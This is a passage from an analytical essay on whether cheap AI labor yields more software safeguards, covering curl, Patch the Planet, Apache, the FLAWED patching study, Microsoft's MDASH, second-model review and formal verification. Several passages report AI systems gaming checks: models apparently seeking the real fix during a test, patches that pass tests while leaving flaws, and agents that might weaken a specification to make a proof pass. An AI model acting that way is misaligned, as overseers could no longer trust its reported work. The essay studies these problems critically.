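Counts of fixes are a better measure, but they give every fix the same weight. curl 8.23.0 came with 24 published vulnerabilities, according to *Daniel's week* of October 16, 2026. The one that could have let a server take over a computer probably mattered more than the other 23 combined, yet it makes up only about 4 percent of the count. Many of the minor ones might never have harmed anybody.

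A fix may also be incomplete. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models patch six complex vulnerabilities under varied conditions. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Even a perfect patch protects only the people who install it. Until they do, the patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

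VulnCheck reports that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs it credits Anthropic with finding, and takes this as evidence that the findings were less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. That may be right, but we would also expect few exploited flaws if Anthropic found dangerous ones first and maintainers fixed them in time. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to estimate how many of the flaws attackers would have found on their own.

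Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, and the curl project often receives reports of the same flaw from several people. If honest researchers keep finding the same flaws independently, attackers with similar tools probably can too, so fixing those flaws quickly is likely to prevent some attacks. Flaws that only one expensive scan can find are less urgent, at least until cheaper models can find them too.

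### How far this applies to building safeguards

curl's experience is most relevant to safeguards that produce a stream of findings or alerts, such as scanners and activity monitors. Each of the 45 findings from OSS Scanner needed its own decision. A permission policy mainly needs review when someone writes or changes it, and it can then block a thousand forbidden actions without anybody looking at them. Cheaper labor could therefore produce many more preventive safeguards than curl's overload suggests, especially if one review covers many uses.

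An organization that builds its own safeguards can also decide how many to build, but curl's maintainers can't control how many people scan their code. They have found ways to slow the work down. When OSS Scanner sent 25 more findings in early December, Stenberg postponed them all until after the next release. That was reasonable for flaws rated low, but a maintainer who postponed every report might miss one like September's.

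In another respect, curl's maintainers had an easier job than people who review permission policies. AI tools often supply a small program that triggers the reported flaw, so the maintainers can at least see that something goes wrong. Permission policies have no such test, so their reviewers may need more time per item, even if there are fewer items.

Cheap AI labor also helped curl. The project added AI code analyzers and review bots to its existing fuzzing and thousands of tests. *Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026 reports that curl had merged code from more than 200 people so far that year, more than in any previous year, and that many of them had evidently used AI. Some newcomers submit fixes for the bug reports that curl now publishes. Five have already had at least ten changes accepted.

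For now, this adds to the review load. Stenberg spends more time on other people's changes, and in October curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at once, partly because some people didn't seem to understand what their agents had written. But if a few of the newcomers become maintainers, AI will have helped increase the number of reviewers. Catalini and colleagues expect automation to remove the routine work that people learn from. At curl, it seems to have helped more beginners start contributing, although one project in one year is weak evidence against a theory about the whole economy.

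One group went much further and used agents to rewrite curl in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks, and the group put the cost at $8,600. Curl's thorough documentation and tests helped by serving as a specification. Stenberg estimates that a language like Rust would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026, so adopting the rewrite could make users safer. But the new version lacked about 200 bug fixes that curl's maintainers had made during those three weeks, and someone will have to keep adding such fixes for as long as people use it.

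## Does cheap labor also produce fixes and lasting defenses?

Curl's maintainers were overwhelmed with reports and had to make most of the repairs themselves. Patch the Planet, which Trail of Bits and OpenAI started in mid-2026, supplies patches as well as reports, and it provides new tests and scanners that projects can keep using. It is some of the most direct evidence that cheap engineering labor can add to a project's defenses, though skilled people still did much of the work.

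### Patch the Planet

For the first week, Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of its engineers and gave them OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* credits the partnership with OpenAI but doesn't state who paid for the engineers' time. Two other companies, Calif and HackerOne, helped with triage and disclosure, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Hussain's *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026).

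The models searched for flaws, while the engineers decided which findings were real and worked on patches with the maintainers. In the first week, which covered 19 projects, the engineers opened 64 pull requests, and maintainers merged 37. At aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, the maintainers wrote their own fixes for a group of privately reported issues and merged all eight within hours. So some open-source maintainers can work very quickly when they get a short list of verified problems.

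Some of the additions should keep working after the engineers leave. At python.org, Trail of Bits installed zizmor, a scanner that looks for security mistakes in a project's automated workflows. The engineers fixed everything it flagged and added it to the site's routine checks, so it can also catch future mistakes. They also tightened the validation of release files. Other projects received new tests and fuzzing harnesses.

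GPT-5.5-Cyber was asked to find remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library. In under a day, it set up a complete fuzzing lab, with harnesses for a dozen entry points and starting inputs taken from existing tests. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its fuzzing experts would have needed two to three weeks, so the saving in time was at least tenfold, similar to the one assumed for the payment service's permission policy. But the lab was used for only one search. It becomes safety infrastructure only if the library's maintainers keep running it, and Trail of Bits was still planning to contribute many of its testing improvements.

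By October 29, 2026, the project had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, according to Trail of Bits' public dashboard. Of these, 1,357 were confirmed. Maintainers had merged 466 fixes, and another 213 were awaiting a decision. Merged fixes came to 23 percent of the reports, compared with 12 percent for Anthropic's open-source scans at about the same time.

Supplying patches probably explains part of the difference, but the two programs also differ in other ways. Patch the Planet works with projects that chose to join, and it counts many bugs that are not vulnerabilities. Its totals may also count similar problems several times. For Scapy, a tool for building and reading network packets, the dashboard has four entries about PostgreSQL database traffic ending a capture session. Even with this much help, there was only about one merged or pending fix for every two confirmed bugs.

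### Writing down what matters before scanning

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source projects run largely by volunteers, tried to reduce the review work in advance. Over three days in August 2026, it scanned 230 code repositories with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, using capacity Anthropic donated. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* explains that before the scan, 75 project committees, responsible for more than 180 repositories, prepared threat models. A threat model describes which parts of the software matter most, which boundaries must hold, what the project trusts by design and what it leaves to whoever runs the software. Apache's security team checked each model against the code.

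A threat model is a kind of specification, and it saved work later. Scans that used one cost about a fifth less because the AI didn't have to rediscover decisions the project had already made. Maintainers also received fewer findings about things they had ruled out. Trail of Bits similarly found that security documentation sharply reduced false positives for PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects.

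Suppose a committee spends ten hours on a threat model that removes thirty irrelevant findings, each of which would have taken half an hour to reject. The committee saves a net five hours on the first scan, and fifteen on any later scan that would have repeated those findings. Agents can also help write the threat model. Apache used an AI tool to draft threat models from a template, then asked the committees to verify and complete them.

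Each of Apache's findings came with a separately reviewed draft patch. The reports ranked findings by how soon a maintainer should address them, given how people use the software, rather than by severity labels alone. That should help with the inflated ratings that bothered other maintainers. Apache reports few false positives, but it hasn't said how many findings or fixes there were, so its results can't yet be compared with Patch the Planet's.

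Apache has also built a lasting scanner of its own. In early 2026, its tooling team began developing an automated system to audit one release-management platform against a published security standard. The system also worked on other code, and the team is turning it into a service for every Apache project. Cheap models filter the code and list what it contains, and an expensive model does the harder analysis. Few volunteer projects could have afforded regular audits by human experts, so cheap AI labor seems to have made this safeguard possible.

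### Work that people would otherwise have skipped

Whether AI increases the number of safeguards depends on what people would have built without it. Anthropic asked its staff a related question in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, conducted 53 interviews and studied records of how employees used its coding agent. Respondents estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27 percent of the work they did with Claude.

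The employees' examples included interactive dashboards and exploratory projects, but also useful, tedious work such as documentation and testing. Tests are safeguards, so some of the extra work added to safety infrastructure. The share that did must be smaller than 27 percent, and is probably much smaller. These estimates are also employees' guesses about a product their employer sells, and it is hard to judge in hindsight what one would have done without a tool.

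For open source, there is even less evidence about what would have happened otherwise. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes between April and October 2025. Patch the Planet had more than six times as many merged by late October 2026, after about five months. Maintainers would eventually have made some of these fixes themselves. Trail of Bits describes part of its work as features that maintainers "had been meaning to get to", which suggests they lacked time more than interest. Patch the Planet has a waiting list, so somebody could compare the projects it has helped with similar ones that are still waiting.

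### How often is an AI-written patch right?

Patches save maintainers little time if most of them are wrong. FLAWED, a study by Mierczuk and colleagues at the password-manager company 1Password, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 on six serious vulnerabilities. These were disclosed between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training. Each fix required changes to several files, functions or code paths. One of the vulnerabilities was Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

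Each model made 540 attempts at each vulnerability, 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three ways of working. In the simplest way, the model wrote one patch with no retries. In the second it could use a checking tool, and in the third it could explore freely. The prompts varied in style and accuracy, and some gave a false cause or recommended the wrong fix. Of the 6,480 patches produced, the researchers set aside 400 because the model seemed to have looked for the real fix.

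To count as a clean fix, a patch had to close every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behavior. The results come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Clean fix | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed behavior | 20.1% |
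| Left the vulnerability at least partly open | 49.3% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but added another | 2.3% |
| Left the vulnerability open and added another | 2.2% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31 percent when the models received only correct information about the flaw and its fix, and fell to 15 percent when they received wrong information. More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, for example, the flaw let attackers pass commands to a component that would run them. The right fix was to replace that component with a restricted one, but the models often filtered certain characters out of the input instead, and an attacker might get past the filter with a different input.

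The grading is the weakest part of the study. The model that wrote each patch and the rival model both graded it against the maintainers' own fix, and the researchers averaged the two grades. A very hostile critique, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), points out that these grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9 percent of the time. The first official fix for Copy Fail contained a small error, which the kernel's maintainers soon corrected. Of the 783 AI patches for that flaw, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught it in only 24. Counting the 224 they missed would raise the share of all patches that added a flaw from about 4.5 percent to about 8 percent.

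Trail of Bits objected that the study was too hard on the models. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) summarizes its review, which found that some prompts specified the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings. Of the patches Trail of Bits examined, 86 percent blocked the supplied attack. It acknowledged that this is far too generous a measure of success, because a patch can block one attack without fully fixing the vulnerability.

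Both sides had something at stake. The FLAWED paper criticizes two patches from Patch the Planet, and its authors had all worked at Trail of Bits, according to Hussain, who also used to work there. 1Password has since acknowledged that its test conditions may have limited what the tools could do. The study also left out stronger models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*. The 26 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how a skilled team with current models would do. The study also has no human comparison, and the first human fix for Copy Fail would have failed a strict test too.

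Two other studies used a wider range of flaws. In one, Northwestern University researchers had AI patch 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects, then ran the patches against the tests that maintainers had written for the true fix (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*). The newest of three generations of Claude stopped the crash about 90 percent of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61 percent of the time. One patch for a bug in the programming language PHP rejected any unusual input, which stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests but broke calls that PHP should accept.

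*PatchBench* (2026) has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. To keep models from reproducing memorized fixes, it alters code and moves known vulnerabilities to new places. It then tests each patch with inputs that should no longer cause a crash and with harmless inputs that should still work. The best agent solved 59 percent of the tasks, according to Wheeler, and there were 67 that no agent solved.

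These tests suggest that models released up to mid-2026 could repair many ordinary flaws, but that blocking the example attack was much easier than repairing the underlying fault. The Northwestern researchers call a patch that only stops the crash "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it makes people think they have solved the problem. That is a fair warning for a project that then closes the report and stops working on the flaw. It goes too far when criminals are already exploiting the flaw with one known input, because even a crude block can give developers time to repair the fault.

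Generating patches costs very little, but someone has to review them to find a clean one. In 1Password's tests, an attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, so at a success rate of 26 percent, one clean fix cost about $8 to $11 to generate. Finding it means reviewing nearly four patches on average. If each review takes an hour, at the $72 an hour that Contrast Security assumed for triage, that adds about $280.

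For complex flaws, Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a reviewer often has to understand the code well enough to have written the patch. If so, an AI patch mostly saves typing. Their argument is strongest for the first patch, though. A reviewer who has worked out how the Spring AI flaw arises needs only a minute or two to reject a second patch that only filters characters.

Better instructions also reduce the number of bad patches. In the Northwestern study, telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on the C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. A maintainer can write those instructions once and reuse them for every later patch.

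### Why available fixes wait

Organizations also have to install each fix, and AI tools are giving them more software to keep up to date. In summer 2026, the Linux Foundation surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. Abby Kearns describes the results in OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). She is the chief executive of ActiveState, which helped sponsor the research.

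Sixty percent of respondents said that AI coding tools had increased the number of outside packages in their code, and only 16 percent said the tools had reduced it. Each package needs updates for as long as the software uses it, and may bring in further packages, which teams review only about half the time. Fifty-eight percent said they were shipping code faster than security review could keep up. Eighty-three percent worried about the maintenance that so many updates require, but only 44 percent felt prepared for it.

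Survey respondents most often attributed delayed fixes to the risk of breaking something (28 percent), followed by lack of time (22 percent). Agents can clearly help with the lack of time by preparing and testing updates. They may also help with the risk of breakage, because a team with good tests can install an update with less fear, and tests are among the safeguards that agents build most cheaply. But the tests have to reflect what the software should do. A patch that broke valid calls would have passed PHP's existing tests.

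Assigning responsibility for AI threats also seems to help. Among teams with a dedicated person or group for them, 43 percent fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23 percent of other teams. Only 30 percent of teams had such a role. The Linux Foundation's report cautions that a related result is a correlation, not proof. The same caution applies here, since organizations that can afford a security team can usually afford faster repairs too.

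Some delays come from how software is put together. An application may contain one component that contains another, and each needs its own patch and release, in order, before the application is safe. An agent can shorten every step, but if a maintainer is on vacation, it can't publish the release for them.

The fear of breaking things is reasonable. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, 2026). The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The US director of national intelligence attributed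 only the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

One outage is weak evidence of how often hurried patching goes wrong, but it shows that a fix can cause the kind of disruption that safeguards exist to prevent. An organization that installs ten times as many patches will have more failures from patching unless it makes each patch less risky, for example by trying it on a few machines first.

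### Who pays for the maintainers' time?

Companies and governments have started many programs to help with the backlog. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, lists five that industry groups announced between May and July:

- Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat
- Athena, from the software company Chainguard
- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation
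- the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, from FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial sector
- the Open Secure AI Alliance, from NVIDIA

Lightwell alone has $5 billion in backing. A Red Hat engineer said its mission is to protect the package versions that Red Hat's business customers use. This suggests much of the money will fund work for those customers, though volunteers will benefit if Red Hat's engineers send their fixes to the original projects. In July, the US government also launched Gold Eagle, a program to receive vulnerability reports and coordinate repairs. The White House said it would work "using the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", so it doesn't seem to include new money for maintainers.

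The sums that have clearly reached maintainers are much smaller. GitHub's fund gives each project $10,000, and the two recent sponsors that Stenberg thanked each gave curl $1,000 a month. Apache's income in 2024 was about $2.4 million, less than 1 percent of the Linux Foundation's $292 million, according to Zorz. If Apache had divided all of it among the 230 repositories it later scanned, each would have received about $10,300, enough for about 140 hours of work at $72 an hour.

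OpenSSL, an encryption library, shows what the workload might cost. By August 2026, its security inbox received about 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from around nine. If each takes four hours, handling them all takes 280 hours a month, or nearly two full-time people. At $72 an hour, that is about $240,000 a year. This figure is rough because the time per report varies so much.

For $5 billion, IBM and Red Hat could pay for that much work at 20,000 projects for a year. The technology industry can evidently afford the reviewers that open source needs, but free riding gives each company a reason to spend the money on its own customers first. Even a generous sponsor can't quickly hire people who know OpenSSL's code well, because most of them probably work on OpenSSL already.

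## Can the checking be automated too?

A sponsor can't quickly hire people who know OpenSSL's code, but an AI agent can read all of it in an afternoon. Reviewing code is skilled programming work, as writing it is, so there is no obvious reason why AI should make only the writing easier. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) expresses the common view that contributions now take less work to create but just as much to review. Suppose agents cut the review of a safeguard from 10 hours to one. The team with 400 building hours and 100 reviewing hours would then finish 100 safeguards a week instead of 10, and neither the builders nor the reviewers would have to wait for the other group.

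### How MDASH filters its own findings

MDASH is the code name of a Microsoft system that searches source code for vulnerabilities and tries to discard its own mistakes before a person sees them. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), it uses more than 100 specialized agents, running on several different models, in five stages:

1. **Prepare:** agents index the code and study past changes to work out where an attacker could get in.
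2. **Scan:** auditor agents examine the likely places and write up suspected flaws with their evidence.
3. **Validate:** a separate group of agents makes the case for and against each finding, mainly on whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and exploit it.
4. **Remove duplicates:** the system merges findings that describe the same flaw.
5. **Prove:** agents build an input that should trigger the flaw, and run it.

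The last stage probably saves people the most time because it produces an input that crashes the program, and anyone can rerun it. The debate in the third stage produces only an opinion. Microsoft describes a finding without such a proof as, in practice, an entry on a triage backlog.

Some proofs need expert knowledge. To trigger a flaw in CLFS, the part of Windows that manages certain log files, an agent has to produce a log file that passes a series of validity checks. Microsoft's engineers wrote a plugin that builds such files. They only had to write it once, and it can help test every later finding in CLFS. In effect, they replaced many hours of review with some hours of building, the kind of work agents have made cheap.

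In one test, MDASH found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in an unpublished device driver, with no false alarms. It also rediscovered 27 of 28 flaws that people had reported in CLFS over five years, and all seven in the Windows component that handles internet traffic. Only the driver test measured false alarms, and it was a single run on one sample program.

Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* explains where a later version failed. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in open-source software, that version produced a crash in 96.5 percent of cases, though not always from the intended flaw. In the other 52 cases, the scan overlooked the flaw 8 times, the validating agents wrongly rejected it 10 times, and the system couldn't produce a working proof 34 times.

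The 10 wrong rejections are a small share of 1,507, but they are the most worrying failures because a person who reads only the approved findings would never see those flaws. The benchmark also can't measure how much work the validating agents saved. Every task contains a real vulnerability, so agents that approved everything would have made none of these 10 errors.

When Microsoft reran the 52 failures with newer models, they solved between 19 and 23, depending on which model built the proofs. In one failure, the original scan had reported vaguely that some cleanup code might free memory that the program would use again, and the validating agents had found no way for this to happen. GPT-5.5 identified the line and function responsible. Another task was to construct a damaged audio file. GPT-5.5-cyber altered the program to report one of its internal values, then tried inputs until that value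 exceeded 128, so it didn't need to understand the audio format well enough to design the file directly.

These results support the view that checking will get cheaper along with everything else. Microsoft says that proving is the main bottleneck for MDASH in real use as well as on the benchmark. More computing power and better models can relieve that bottleneck, unlike a shortage of volunteers.

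However, running the program can confirm only some kinds of flaw. Memory errors are the best case, because a standard tool can report when a program touches memory it shouldn't. Excess permissions don't cause a crash, so a person still has to judge them. Confirming a flaw is also little help in checking its fix, as with the AI patches that stopped a crash but broke something else.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

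*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used MDASH on six open-source projects and reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports. The projects were AutoGPT (an AI agent), Caddy (a web server), Express (a JavaScript web framework), FastMCP (which connects AI models to outside tools), ImageMagick (an image-processing program), and Netty (a Java networking library). All six had taken part in GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund.

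People did a good deal of the filtering. According to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), a Microsoft model did the first scan and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix for each real problem. They spent an average of about two days per project.

If that means two days of one person's time, the checking took 12 working days, or about an hour for each of the 99 reports. If all seven researchers worked for both days, it took 84 working days, or nearly seven hours per report. At the half hour per finding that Contrast Security assumed, reading even 2,000 raw findings would have taken 1,000 hours. The pilot's manual checks took about 100 to 670 hours, not counting any time people spent removing duplicates. So automation seems to have saved a lot of labor, but each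 report that reached a maintainer still cost roughly $70 to $490 in expert time, at $72 an hour.

By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. The share fixed, about 56 percent, is much higher than the 12 percent of Anthropic's open-source reports that maintainers had patched at about the same time, or Patch the Planet's 23 percent. Careful checking and suggested fixes probably helped, but 99 reports spread over six projects are also far easier to handle than thousands, and these maintainers had already shown an interest in security by applying to GitHub's fund. The 14 released fixes matter more to users, because most of them can't install a fix until it is in a release.

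An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that reports with verified suggestions made the work much more efficient. But a Netty maintainer said the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them, which depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

*Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar result for the Linux kernel. Microsoft researchers' work with MDASH led to 59 bug reports, 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs. For eight of the flaws, they also demonstrated an attack that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine, so a kernel developer who receives the attack knows the flaw is real.

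How much the filtering helps also depends on who does it. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that outsiders can't help much with triage unless the maintainers already trust them. A maintainer who doesn't know the sender has to check the report from scratch, and might as well run a model and read its output. The pilot avoided this problem because the six projects already had a relationship with GitHub. A stranger using the same software and checking just as carefully would have saved the maintainers less time.

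### Asking a second model

When no test can settle a question, a developer can at least get a second opinion from another model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song 2026) measured how useful that is. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. The errors included wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. The reviewers were the same Claude model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

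Single reviews missed most of the errors. GPT-5.4 caught just under 40 percent on average, Claude in a fresh session caught 27 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 20 to 24 percent. Only about three in ten of the findings from GPT-5.4 and Claude matched a planted error. Song counted everything outside the 150 planted errors as a false alarm, so some of the other findings may have been real mistakes that Claude had made by accident. But some were clearly wrong, such as claims that a feature or tool didn't exist when the reviewer just hadn't seen it in training.

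Two reviews caught more errors when they came from different models. In one run, Claude caught 56 errors and GPT-5.4 caught 64, with 35 in common, so together they caught 85 (56.7 percent). Two reviews by Claude caught only 64 (42.7 percent). The 56.7 percent was the best result for a mixed pair. Across all runs, mixed pairs caught between 45 and 57 percent.

The gain may also have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from pairing two different models. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 caught 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair caught 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

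Even different models tend to miss the same things. If the misses of Claude and GPT-5.4 had been unrelated, we would expect the two to have about 24 errors in common and to catch 96 between them. They had 35 in common and caught 85. Song also cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

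This becomes more important as reviewers improve. Suppose a firm's policies contain 1,000 dangerous permissions, and each of two AI reviewers misses 10 percent of them. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 10. But suppose 80 of the permissions are dangerous for a reason neither model recognizes, such as an unwritten rule in the finance department, and each model misses another 20 at random. Each still misses 100, so testing either model alone would give the same result as before, but together they miss about 80. A third reviewer would reduce the number to one if the misses were unrelated, but if it doesn't know the rule either, the number stays at about 80, and the firm may be far too confident because three reviewers approved everything.

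Repeating a review doesn't necessarily help either. Claude did significantly worse when it reviewed its work a second time in the same conversation than when it did a single review in a fresh session. That was the only significant difference among the nine comparisons in Song's main test of individual reviews. Other models seemed much better than Claude at finding errors in Claude's tutorials, and Claude was slightly better on code, but Song didn't test whether these differences were significant.

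Song acknowledges weaknesses in the experiment. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Some records of Claude's reviews can't be verified. Newer models also outperform the ones in the study, so 56.7 percent is a poor guide to what AI reviewers could catch by the end of 2026.

A mediocre reviewer can still be worth using if it costs almost nothing. For the team that could deploy 100 unreviewed safeguards, 20 of them faulty, skipping review was worthwhile only if a faulty safeguard did less than 3.5 times as much harm as a working one did good. If AI reviewers catch 56.7 percent of the faulty safeguards, and agents redo any good ones the reviewers wrongly reject, fewer than 9 faulty ones get through and the limit rises to about 8. The higher limit would cover more kinds of scanner and test, but probably not an access rule that protects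 the signing key.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal verification avoids the problem of two reviewers sharing a blind spot, because the checker doesn't form an opinion about the code. Take a small function from the payment service. A customer asks for a refund, and the function returns the amount requested or the amount originally paid, whichever is smaller. The specification is that the refund never exceeds the payment. A proof might go like this:

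- If the request is larger than the payment, the function returns the payment, which doesn't exceed itself.
- Otherwise, the function returns the request, which in this case is no larger than the payment.

A proof checker takes a proof written in a precise version of this language and accepts a step only if it is a definition, a stated assumption, or the result of applying one of a short list of logical rules to earlier steps. If a proof leaves out the second case or uses a made-up rule, the checker rejects it, whether a professor or an unreliable language model wrote it. Kleppmann points out that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, since a model that invents a step just has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so a false proof is very unlikely to get through.

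A reviewer therefore doesn't have to read the proof, which can be very long. Kleppmann uses the operating-system kernel seL4 as an example. By 2009, verifying its 8,700 lines of C had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day's work and 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

At $72 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, 20 person-years cost about $2.9 million, or roughly $330 per line of code. If agents made proofs a hundred times cheaper, verifying a kernel of that size would cost about $29,000, which many companies would pay to protect an important component. At that lower price per line, verifying the 1.8-million-line application that Contrast Security scanned would still cost about $6 million. Companies may therefore verify small, critical pieces of code long before they verify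 whole applications. The price per line could be quite different for other programs, since seL4's developers wrote it with verification in mind.

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. At the time, a human specialist still had to guide the models, but he expected the process to become fully automatic within a few years. Developers would then describe the properties they wanted, and an agent would write both the program and its proof. Nobody would need to read the code, just as few programmers today read the machine code a compiler produces. Kleppmann thinks the limiting factor will soon be how long engineers take to realize that the methods have become practical.

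The prediction is plausible because much of the obstacle was labor that agents can do, with instant and reliable feedback at every step. But Kleppmann gives no measured cost for an AI-assisted proof of a real program, so we can't tell from the essay how near that point is. And because users bear much of the cost of bugs, some developers may skip even a fairly cheap proof.

### When the specification is wrong

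The refund function has a serious flaw, even though its proof is correct. If somebody requests a refund of minus $50, the function returns minus $50 because that is less than the payment, and the payment service charges the customer $50 more. The specification set a maximum refund but didn't rule out negative ones. Any proof checker would accept the proof, because the function meets the specification.

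A finance manager would probably notice this mistake in a one-line specification, but it would be harder to spot in a specification that covers thousands of lines of code and several departments. Kleppmann acknowledges that reading and writing formal specifications takes expertise and careful thought, but considers it vastly easier than writing proofs by hand. He expects agents to help by translating between formal and ordinary language, though details may get lost. An agent could also look for gaps by generating strange examples, such as a negative refund, and asking a person whether to allow each one. This could help because people are often better at judging an example than at listing every rule in advance.

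A reviewer also has to check what the proof assumes. An agent under pressure to finish could weaken the specification or add a convenient assumption, such as that no request is ever negative. Proof software can usually list all of a proof's assumptions, so checking them takes much less time than reading the proof. But the listed assumptions may not hold in the real world. A proof about a program usually assumes that the processor works as its manual describes, and attackers have sometimes exploited processors that don't.

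### Why proofs don't reach inside an AI model

Large AI models are even harder to verify because their behavior is difficult to specify. To prove that a model will never help anyone plan a cyberattack, a developer would need a precise definition of "help" that covers hints, partial answers and answers to requests disguised as homework. That definition would also make the misuse filter much easier to build.

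Even if the developer settled for an imperfect definition, it would still have to prove something about the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. It couldn't try every request, because a model that recognizes 100,000 different tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible requests of just 100 tokens. Proofs about ordinary programs avoid trying every input by using structure that a programmer put there on purpose, such as the two cases in the refund function. Training produces weights without any such plan, and researchers understand only parts of the resulting structure. They have proved narrow facts about small networks, for example that tiny changes to an image can't change how the network labels it, but this is very far from proving that a large model is safe.

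Developers can apply proofs to the ordinary software around a model instead. They could prove that an agent running in an isolated environment can open network connections only through a monitored gateway. That would hold however capable or badly behaved the agent was, as long as the assumptions about the hardware and the rest of the system were right. But a proof about network access wouldn't stop an agent that is allowed to edit code from writing bad code. The developer would still need evaluations and activity monitors, neither of which gives a guarantee.

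### What people would still have to decide

Reviewing a permission policy, for example, can involve both easy and difficult parts. The policy has a finite number of rules, so a program can search it for any chain of permissions that leads from the web server to the signing key. The search takes very little computing time and gives a definite answer. An agent can also check which permissions the service has used in the past year and find the code that uses each one. But neither check shows whether the refund job should be able to change old ledger lines.

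| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Does this input crash the program? | Running the program |
| Can the web server reach the signing key? | A search of the policy's rules |
| Does the program meet its specification? | A proof and a proof checker |
| Does this bug matter to users? | Someone who knows how people use the software |
| Should the refund job be able to change old ledger lines? | The finance department |

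Open-source maintainers describe the same division. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, writes that AI-written reports to QEMU, a program that imitates a whole computer in software, now usually come with a test case. One report, nearly 4,000 words long, included a custom test program. A reader could work out, after some time, that corrupting the data sent when a virtual machine moves between computers made the receiving program stop. The test showed that this happens, but QEMU would probably need a specialist to judge whether it matters, because that depends on who could corrupt the data.

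In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026) gives the example of inputs that make a program run very slowly. If strangers can send such inputs to a public website, they can shut it down. If only the program's own user can supply them, there may be nothing to fix. The maintainer can't always know which case applies, because other people decide how to use the software. Somebody may also have already published a CVE with an alarming score, in which case users will keep asking about it until the maintainer changes the code.

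AI can help with these questions too. An agent could search thousands of public projects and tell the maintainer whether any of them passes a function data from strangers. That would turn much of the specialist's judgment into a question of fact. But the answer to the ledger question depends partly on what the firm wants and how much risk it will accept. An agent can explain the options, and its advice may be better than a hurried manager's guess, but the firm still has to decide or choose to let the agent decide.

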